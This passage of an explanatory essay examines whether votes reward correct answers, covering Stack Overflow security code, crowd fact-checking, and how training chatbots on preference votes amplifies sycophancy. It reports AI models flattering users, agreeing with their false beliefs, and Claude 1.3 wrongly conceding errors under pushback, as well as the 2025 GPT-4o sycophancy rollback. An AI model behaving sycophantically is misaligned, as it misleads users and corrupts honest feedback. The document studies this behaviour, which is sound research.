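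### Three numbers to report

The first number is **overall accuracy**, the share of questions on which the answer with the most votes is correct. If *w* is the share of questions that most voters get right, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the accuracies on those questions and on the rest, then

overall accuracy = *w* *A*₁ + (1 − *w*) *A*₂.

In the example, the overall score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Another voting system that got 95% of the 800 and 20% of the 200 right would also score 0.80, although it would be far better at finding correct minority answers. The overall score also depends on the mix of questions, so an auditor who deliberately collects more hard ones should weight the results by how often each kind comes up on the site.

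The second number is therefore *A*₂, the **accuracy on items where most voters are wrong**. If the auditor uses the same votes to pick the items and to score them, a simple majority will get all of them wrong by definition. The auditor should instead ask a separate sample of similar people what they believe before they see any answers. The auditor can then use the helpfulness votes to see whether readers changed their minds after reading a correct answer, as they might if it explained where the blood goes.

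A small preliminary sample makes the vote look better than it is. If 25 people answered each of the 1,000 questions, most people would be wrong on about 188 of the 200 hard questions and, by chance, on about 14 of the other 800. The main crowd of 101 would get those 14 right, so *A*₂ would be about 7% when it should be close to zero.

The audit also needs enough of these items. If voting selects none of 20 correct minority answers, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it selects none of 200, the upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

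The first two numbers show only which answer won. The third, the **vote gap**, is the helpfulness ratio of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect answer to the same question. If everyone votes for the answer they believe, the gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on the 800 questions and 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 on the other 200. The average over all 1,000 is 0.26. An auditor should report the gap separately for the two groups, because readers can't see from the positive average that accuracy carries a large penalty on one question in five.

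The paired answers should be similar in style and exposure, since length, a confident tone and extra readers can all attract votes. The cleanest approach is to write both answers at the same length and in the same tone, then show them in random order to equal numbers of people. If that isn't possible, the auditor can pair existing answers from the same page that have similar lengths and dates.

### Votes on secure and insecure code

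Programming advice suits this kind of audit because experts can check whether code breaks a known security rule. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) audited Stack Overflow answers this way in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They extracted 25,855 pieces of Java code that probably used security functions. Because that was far too many to check by hand, they kept only those that appeared more than once in nearly the same form, and labelled them according to written rules. Code counted as insecure if, for example, it encrypted data with a fixed key or protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. They ended up with 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

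The insecure answers had a mean score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Of the 536 answers that the asker had marked as accepted, 239 (45%) were insecure.

That 45% matches the share of insecure answers overall. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so by this measure acceptance didn't favor insecure answers, but it wasn't a useful sign of security either.

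The higher average score of insecure answers probably comes from a few very popular ones, and a typical insecure answer probably did no better than a typical secure one. A rank test, which compares the order of the scores and so gives little weight to extreme values, found no significant difference (p = 0.97).

The pages with insecure answers also averaged about twice as many views, 36,580 against 18,713. If scores rose in proportion to views, the extra views would raise a score of 5 to about 10, which would account for roughly half of the nine-point gap. This correction is rough because Stack Overflow counts views of the whole page, not of individual answers.

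Chen and colleagues conclude that readers cannot rely on votes to identify secure answers. Their results support this conclusion well but are weak evidence that voters prefer insecure code.

### Why insecure answers get votes

Insecure answers were most common on questions about SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt an internet connection and check the server's identity. Of 505 answers on this subject, 355 (70%) were insecure, so a reader who trusted the majority would have followed insecure advice. However, this does not show that the secure view was in the minority among voters, because nobody asked them what they believed about security.

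Many of the insecure answers contained code that accepts any certificate a server presents. This removes the connection error so the program runs, but it also lets an attacker pose as the server and read everything the program sends. Chen and colleagues think that many people voted for this code because it was simple and fixed their problem. If so, they voted honestly, since the site's button asks whether an answer is useful. Running the code would not have changed their minds, because the flaw appears only when someone attacks.

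The largest group of near-identical insecure code in the study came from 32 answers, 13 of which askers had accepted. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had comments pointing out the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning.

Some votes may have been reasonable when people cast them. Researchers exposed several of the flaws in 2011 and 2012, after the earliest insecure answers had begun collecting votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, examined 52,177 answers that had attracted a comment calling them obsolete, deprecated or out of date. About three-quarters of the comments were right. About 44% of the answers were accepted, and the researchers found no case in which the asker later accepted a different answer instead. An auditor should therefore compare each vote with what experts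 knew on the day it was cast, which would require most sites to start recording vote dates.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, an earlier study of code copied into Android apps, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) found slightly lower scores for insecure answers. Insecure answers had a mean score of 4.4 and secure ones 4.8, even though the insecure answers had nearly twice as many views (8,117 against 4,341). Secure answers therefore scored 1.1 points per thousand views, and insecure ones 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' data, the same calculation gives 0.27 for secure answers and 0.38 for insecure ones.

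The two studies' results may differ because Fischer and colleagues counted only code that developers had copied into apps, while Chen and colleagues counted only code that people had posted more than once. Neither team compared secure and insecure answers to the same question, so differences between topics could also explain either result.

Fischer and colleagues found that insecure answers scored higher when a comment warned about the security flaw, averaging 15.5 points compared with 6.2 for those without a warning. The difference probably comes from readership rather than from warnings attracting votes. An answer with many readers is more likely both to gain votes and to be read by someone who notices the flaw, and that person can cast only one downvote.

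### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Crowds have done much better in experiments on news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 of the articles that Facebook's systems had selected as widely shared, possibly misleading or about civic and health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence, taking an average of 36 seconds per article.

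The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers then drew crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see who had published the article, the average rating from a crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating.

This comparison somewhat overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three people's ratings is less erratic than one person's and therefore easier to match. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would imply about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. This is still impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline.

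Allen and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could separate true articles from the rest. Given one of each, chosen at random, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74% to 78% for the others. The fact-checkers were unanimous on only about half the articles, so part of the crowd's apparent error may come from errors in the fact-checkers' own ratings.

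The researchers used the crowd's ratings to label each article as true or not, and the labels were right for about 83% of the unanimous articles. They did not report whether most people misjudged the remaining articles in the same way, so the experiment gives a good estimate of overall accuracy but not of *A*₂.

### What the fact-checking crowds did differently

The participants answered a different question from Stack Overflow's voters. They rated how true, accurate, reliable, trustworthy, objective and unbiased an article was, and whether the event had happened. They weren't asked whether the article was helpful, so they had no reason to reward an article for being convenient.

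They also worked alone, on randomly chosen articles, and received the same payment whatever they answered. Stack Overflow's voters choose what to vote on and can see an answer's score before voting. Political balance also helped, because mistakes by one party's supporters could offset mistakes by the other's. It would not correct a mistake that both parties' supporters made, and Allen and colleagues warn that a majority could approve falsehoods about a small ethnic minority.

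These differences may not fully explain the results, because the tasks also differed. People can often recognize a dubious headline from general knowledge, but few programmers can recognize a weak encryption setting without training.

The choice of articles matters even when crowds are asked directly about truth. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested crowds on 135 popular articles from sources with a record of publishing false stories. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct. With simple counting rules, random crowds and politically balanced crowds were right less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people who knew a lot about politics were right 64% of the time. A single fact-checker agreed with the other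 fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time.

In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), their own comparison of the two experiments, the researchers point out that many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so fact-checkers and journalists had had time to establish whether the stories were true. Godel and colleagues' participants also read whole articles and saw none from mainstream sources, whose articles ordinary people find easier to judge. Because the experiments differed in all three ways, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

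If age mattered, the older articles may have been easier because the truth had already become the consensus. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) describes research by Zhao and Naaman that gives this idea some support. The crowd they studied was as accurate as experts but often relied on what professionals had already established. Such a crowd could spread a correction widely but would be less useful on the first day of a false story, when few people know the correct answer.

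Searching for evidence can improve crowd judgments. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had liberal and conservative raters judge 374 articles. Some only read the article before judging it, while others also had to look for evidence and link to the best they found. Panels of sixteen or more people who had searched matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. Searching also reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

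People's judgments of news can depend on both whether it is true and whether they agree with it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also more sceptical of news that conflicted with their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations. But the researchers found no evidence that political agreement affected how well people told true news from false.

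These findings are compatible if people rate unwelcome news lower by about the same amount whether it is true or false. The gap in ratings between true and false stories then stays the same as long as both are equally unwelcome. But a correct minority answer usually competes with a false one that most voters find more agreeable. Voters' preference for truth then favors the correct answer while their preference for agreement favors the false one, and an average over all news stories cannot show which preference is stronger.

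## Votes on AI answers

People who compare two chatbot replies usually don't see how others voted, but they can still prefer the reply that matches their own beliefs. When a developer trains a reward model on thousands of these choices, the model's scores reflect what most of the raters believed, even though none of them was trying to agree with the others.

### How a misconception becomes a score

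Suppose a developer shows raters two equally well-written replies about nosebleeds. One correctly recommends leaning forward, and the other recommends tilting the head back. Of the raters, 65% believe in tilting back. Everyone chooses the reply that matches their belief 80% of the time and the other reply 20% of the time, perhaps because they liked its tone or weren't paying attention. The correct reply then wins this share of comparisons:

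0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.41.

If a share *m* of raters hold the misconception and each rater chooses the reply that matches their belief with probability *a*, raters choose the correct reply 0.5 + (*a* − 0.5)(1 − 2*m*) of the time. So if raters favour their own beliefs at all (*a* > 0.5), the correct reply loses most comparisons whenever more than half of them hold the misconception. In that case, the jury theorem implies that adding raters would only make a majority vote for the wrong reply more likely.

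Developers commonly turn these wins and losses into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each item a strength *s*, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is *s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂). A reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength, *r* = ln *s*. Substituting this gives the formula for reward models from the first section, in which a reply that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

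By the same formula, a reply that wins a share *p* of comparisons has a lead of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The correct nosebleed reply won 41% of comparisons, so its lead is ln(0.41/0.59), or −0.36. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly therefore scores the correct reply 0.36 points below the wrong one.

Raters may change their minds while reading. To win half of its comparisons, the correct reply would need to convert about 23% of the people who hold the misconception, which is possible. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which, in 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with participants and they then switched to its side. But a rater who compares two replies also reads the wrong one, which can be persuasive too.

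### What training does with the score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Training usually balances two aims, raising the score and keeping the chatbot close to what it was before. At the best balance, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

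old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of the training. In the nosebleed example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the correct reply by 0.69. The table shows how often two chatbots would give the correct advice, one that started out right 60% of the time and one that started out right 99% of the time:

| Strength of training (β) | Chatbot that started at 60% | Chatbot that started at 99% |
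|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 72.2% |

The raters preferred the wrong reply by only 59 to 41, but after the strongest training the first chatbot gave it 96% of the time. Even people who knew that reply was wrong then received it. The second chatbot did better because it rarely wrote the wrong reply before training, which left little to reinforce.

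A developer can also use the scores without further training, by having the chatbot write several replies and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Suppose the first chatbot writes four replies and every wrong one outscores every correct one, by however small a margin. The user then gets correct advice only when all four replies are correct, which happens 13% of the time. In practice, scores also depend on wording, so some correct replies would still score highest.

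Average scores can mislead a developer about whether training will make a chatbot agree with users' mistakes more or less often. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Its corrections all score 1, while its agreeing replies score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the rest of the time. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and mild training (β = 0.5) reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. Stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 85%, because it favors the few agreeing replies that score 3 much more heavily. Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of reversal. A mild trial run may therefore not show what stronger training will do.

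### Agreeing with the majority or with the user

In the nosebleed example, the question is neutral, and the trained chatbot gives everyone the same wrong advice. Sycophancy is a different fault, in which the chatbot tells each user what they already believe. Training on votes can cause this too if the prompts reveal people's beliefs.

Suppose each rater writes her own prompt, mentions what she normally does about a nosebleed, and then chooses the reply that agrees with her 80% of the time. A reward model that fits these votes rewards agreement itself. It scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, whether she says that she leans forward, which is correct, or tilts her head back, which is wrong.

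A tester can distinguish the two faults by asking the same question twice, reversing the user's stated opinion the second time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, recommends this check, along with using questions with known answers and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with the user. Raters may share the user's belief, or they may find agreement more supportive even when they don't share it. The paper conjectures, without testing it, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens with thumbs votes and on Arena.

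### Evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues were among the first to look for sycophancy in the votes themselves. They began by testing five AI assistants. When a user replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

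The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the time which reply people had preferred, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

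Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies. However, GPT-4 judged whether replies were truthful and whether they matched the user's beliefs, and nobody checked the replies against known answers.

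Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model behind Claude 2 to optimize replies. Stronger optimization increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When they used the model to choose the best of several replies, the chosen replies were more truthful if they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation. The model could apparently give high scores to more truthful replies than the ones it normally favoured.

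A newer analysis suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the agreeableness of preferred and rejected replies in three collections. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) recorded the votes of real users. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

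| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. But agreement is often appropriate. When a user's factual claim was correct, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, and in those cases preferring agreement also means preferring accuracy.

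The collections differed most when agreement was inappropriate. For moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader labelled invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation of sycophancy, that raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the overall averages, but a developer who trained on the Chatbot Arena votes would reward agreement with these invalid claims more than agreement with true facts.

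The grader, an AI model, matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples and experts' labels on 93% of another 99. That makes it a reasonable measure of agreeableness, but it cannot replace known answers, especially on moral questions.

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with known answers, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 128 replies to each question, instructing the AI to agree with the user in half of them and to correct the mistake in the other half. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as their theory predicts.

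This is good evidence that real reward models sometimes score a user's mistake above the truth, and that optimization makes the problem worse when they do. It is weaker evidence about the cause. A reward model may misjudge a reply because its raters liked agreement, or because it lacks the information to identify the correct answer.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false claim. For the user who says she tilts her head back, the penalty would be 1.39 points, which cancels the wrong reply's lead. To apply the penalty, the developer must already know which claims are false.

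### Do people rate agreeing answers higher?

Preference data cannot fully separate agreement from the other qualities of a reply, but an experiment can randomly assign whether a reply agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with personal advice. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant then saw an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum, and judged it from the poster's point of view. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

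Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

In the first experiment, people preferred the answer that contradicted the forum's consensus, so conformity cannot explain their ratings. But the experiments don't show that people preferred a false answer, because a forum's verdict on a quarrel is also only opinion. After reading the sycophantic AI's replies or talking to it, participants rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the second. A vote cast after reading an answer therefore partly reflects beliefs that the answer has just strengthened.

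*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment on claims known to be true or false. The researchers randomly assigned 128 psychology students a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant and never told them whether its advice was right. The students rated the helpful assistants' reliability at 4.5 on average and the other two kinds at 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistants were no more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones.

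The experiment had only 35 to 50 students in each group, so it could have missed a real difference in the ratings. In an otherwise identical experiment, the students did get feedback after each conversation, and they gradually came to rely on some assistants more than others. Someone who clicks thumbs-up as soon as an answer appears is more like the students without feedback, because she hasn't yet had a chance to find out whether the answer works.

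### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

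OpenAI gave a longer explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update included changes to memory, fresher data and a reward signal based on thumbs votes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

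For example, suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing reply, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1.39 points higher. If the developer adds the two signals, the agreeing reply gets the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than about 72% of the main signal's weight, so changing the weights alone can reverse the chatbot's behaviour.

OpenAI's testing didn't catch the problem. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, but the company judged their reactions partly by thumbs votes and side-by-side preferences. If such votes favour agreement, they are a poor test of whether training on votes has made a model too agreeable. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later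 called "the wrong call".

OpenAI knows more than anyone else about what went into the update, so its account deserves weight. But it described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. Other changes may have mattered as much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without any new training. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

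### What arena voters reward

Arena visitors write their own questions and choose between replies from two unnamed models. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits go with winning these votes. For each trait, an AI annotator picked the reply that showed more of it. The researchers then calculated how far the annotator's picks agreed with the human votes beyond chance, and multiplied the result by the share of pairs in which the annotator could pick a reply. This number, which they call the trait's strength, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trait does not help predict the vote.

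| Trait of the reply | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

This table doesn't show that voters care more about length than about truth, because strength also depends on how often the two replies differ. Suppose one reply is more correct in only 20% of pairs, while one is longer in 90%. A strength of 0.11 for correctness would then mean that voters chose the more correct reply 78% of the time when there was one, and a strength of 0.16 for length would mean that they chose the longer reply 59% of the time. Correctness can therefore have a low strength because both models usually get the answer right.

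Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated the replies, so "more factually correct" means that Gemini rated a reply as more correct. If Gemini makes the same mistake as the voters, the votes will appear to reward accuracy. The penalty for admitting uncertainty is small, but it could especially hurt correct minority answers, since an honest writer may well acknowledge that most people believe something else.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined style in more detail in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. They rated the models with the Bradley-Terry formula and added terms for differences in formatting, length and language. A reply had 11% higher odds of winning if it was one standard deviation ahead of its rival in use of bold text, 8% higher for the same lead in length, and 17% higher for the same lead in variety of vocabulary.

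If these associations were causal, a correct nosebleed reply with all three advantages would win 49% of comparisons instead of 41%. Good presentation could therefore offset most of the misconception's effect on votes in this example, but it could help a wrong answer just as much.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. The fully adjusted ranking agreed less closely with most capability tests than the raw ranking did, although it should have agreed more closely if style had been hiding the models' real abilities. Across the 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 for the adjusted one. The adjusted ranking also had a lower correlation on five of the six narrower tests. The samples were small, so these comparisons don't prove that the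 adjustment made the ranking worse. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case removing the effect of style also removes some information about quality.

Style effects and agreement effects need different remedies. Adjusting for style would leave the nosebleed result at 59 to 41, because the two replies in that example have the same style. Adjusting for agreement would require knowing what each voter believed, which the votes don't record. None of the arena studies checked individual answers against known truths, so they don't show how often a correct minority answer loses.

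Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors could choose either reply, call it a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among repeat voters, so a changing audience doesn't explain the increase.

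Comparisons were steadier, with no trend in 2024 in the stronger model's share of decisive votes. A developer who compares this year's thumbs-down rate with last year's may therefore mistake rising expectations for a worse product. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that votes on unchanged models can correct for this. When they estimated each month's drift from votes on other unchanged pairs, a model's average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But stable comparisons can still favor the wrong answer. If the raters' beliefs stayed the same, the correct nosebleed reply would keep losing 59 to 41.

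Companies can also train for these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. A higher win rate also doesn't mean the model became less accurate. Still, testing many versions and publishing the one voters like best is a form of best-of-N selection, so any preference voters have for agreement would influence which version the public gets.

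### Choosing annotators who agree

Many of the comparisons in preference data come from paid annotators, and developers need to identify the careless ones. One simple method is to check how often each annotator agrees with the majority. This works well for filtering out people who click at random, but it can also exclude people who know more than the others.

Suppose a screening test has 100 comparisons. Everyone believes the right answer on 80 of them, and most annotators share a misconception on the other 20. As before, people choose the reply that matches their belief 80% of the time. An annotator who holds the common misconceptions will match the majority's belief on about 80 comparisons. One who knows the truth on all 20 will match it on about 68 (64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20), and one who clicks at random will match it on about 50.

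A pass mark of 60 removes nearly everyone who clicks at random but few others. A pass mark of 75 also removes most of the informed annotators. If no informed annotators were left, the correct nosebleed reply would win 20% of its comparisons instead of 41%, and its score would be 1.39 points below the wrong reply's instead of 0.36.

Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree has a similar effect. If three random raters from the original group judge each pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous results, the correct reply wins 0.41³/(0.41³ + 0.59³), or 25%, of the remaining comparisons. The filtered data contain a larger share of errors on this question than the original votes did, although they look more reliable because the raters all agree.

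Screening annotators against known answers avoids this problem, at least on the subjects the test covers. Choosing experts may also help. Findeis and colleagues found that experts in the MultiPref collection preferred longer replies slightly less strongly than non-experts did. The strength of this preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, compared with 0.37 in both non-expert sets. This doesn't show that the experts chose correct answers more often.

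### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge replies and may keep only the comparisons on which most of the judges agree. AI judges' preferences can differ from people's. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer replies slightly more than the human annotators did, with a strength of 0.38. The judges' instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

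Adding more judges corrects such errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. They compared the judges' choices with reference labels on 1,133 pairs of replies, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

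*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. By this measure the ten judges were worth about 3.5. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 4.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.9.

Better judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even though they came from three different companies. The panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

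Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote of the same three judges was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the judges' individual average of 71%.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the first set of pairs, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. The researchers suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors before choosing how to count the votes.

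Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) showed in *Unanimously Wrong* that even a unanimous vote can be weak evidence. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer each medical exam question eight times. On MedQA, a standard question set, all eight answers agreed from the start on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is written for experts, the model was unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

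The eight votes came from one model, so they were bound to share its misconceptions. The 79% figure therefore isn't an error rate for panels of different or stronger judges.

Wang and colleagues tried to expose mistakes in unanimous answers by searching for evidence against each answer and asking the model again. With neutral instructions on MedQA, the majority answer changed for 12.0% of the 100 unanimous answers that were wrong and 3.6% of those that were right. A changed answer was therefore a useful warning sign, but 88 of the wrong answers stayed the same.

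## How Community Notes turns ratings into a decision

Agreement between judges who make the same mistakes is weak evidence, whether the judges are AI models or supporters of one political party. X's bridging algorithm therefore checks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and X tells contributors that the system is "not a popularity contest".

Suppose a post advises people to tilt their heads back during a nosebleed, and a contributor writes a note telling them to lean forward instead. At first only other contributors can see the note. If enough of them rate it helpful, including contributors who have tended to disagree in past ratings, X shows it to everyone.

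### How a note finds its raters

Human contributors rate AI-written notes the same way they rate any others. The R Street Institute, in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026.

During the Birdwatch pilot, most ratings came from people who came across a note while using Twitter normally, according to *Birdwatch*, Twitter's own paper on the algorithm (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Contributors who followed a post's author were therefore more likely than others to rate the notes on it.

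X also suggests notes for contributors to rate. According to X's guide, it chooses them partly by how recent the post is, how many likes and reposts the post will probably get, the note writer's record, and the note's current score. X looks for notes that did well with their first raters and may be close to the threshold for display. If the first few people to rate the nosebleed note were taught to tilt their heads back, they may rate it poorly, and X may then suggest it to fewer people who would rate it differently.

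### The formula

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In X's public data from June 2025, 59.6% of ratings were helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% in between, as Truong, Wu and colleagues found in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). X leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten. It then fits this formula to the rest:

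predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

- The **overall mean** is the starting point for every prediction. When Truong and colleagues ran X's code on the real data, it came out at 0.17. The average rating was about 0.61, so the other terms account for most of it.
- **Rater leniency** is one person's tendency to call notes helpful, whatever they contain.
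- The **note intercept** is the part of a note's support that leniency and viewpoints don't explain. X treats it as the note's helpfulness.
- **Viewpoints** are positions on a line with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side, multiplying their positions gives a positive number, which raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, the prediction falls.

X infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without asking about their politics. Contributors who rate the same notes in similar ways end up close together. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared these viewpoints with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that they still correspond broadly to left and right.

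To fit the formula, a program starts with a rough guess for every term and predicts all the ratings. It adds up the squared errors, adjusts each term slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this many times. The total also includes a penalty for large values, called regularisation. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, each leniency score and the overall mean, plus 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Without this penalty, a note with only five ratings could easily get an extreme score by chance.

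### Two notes, one shown

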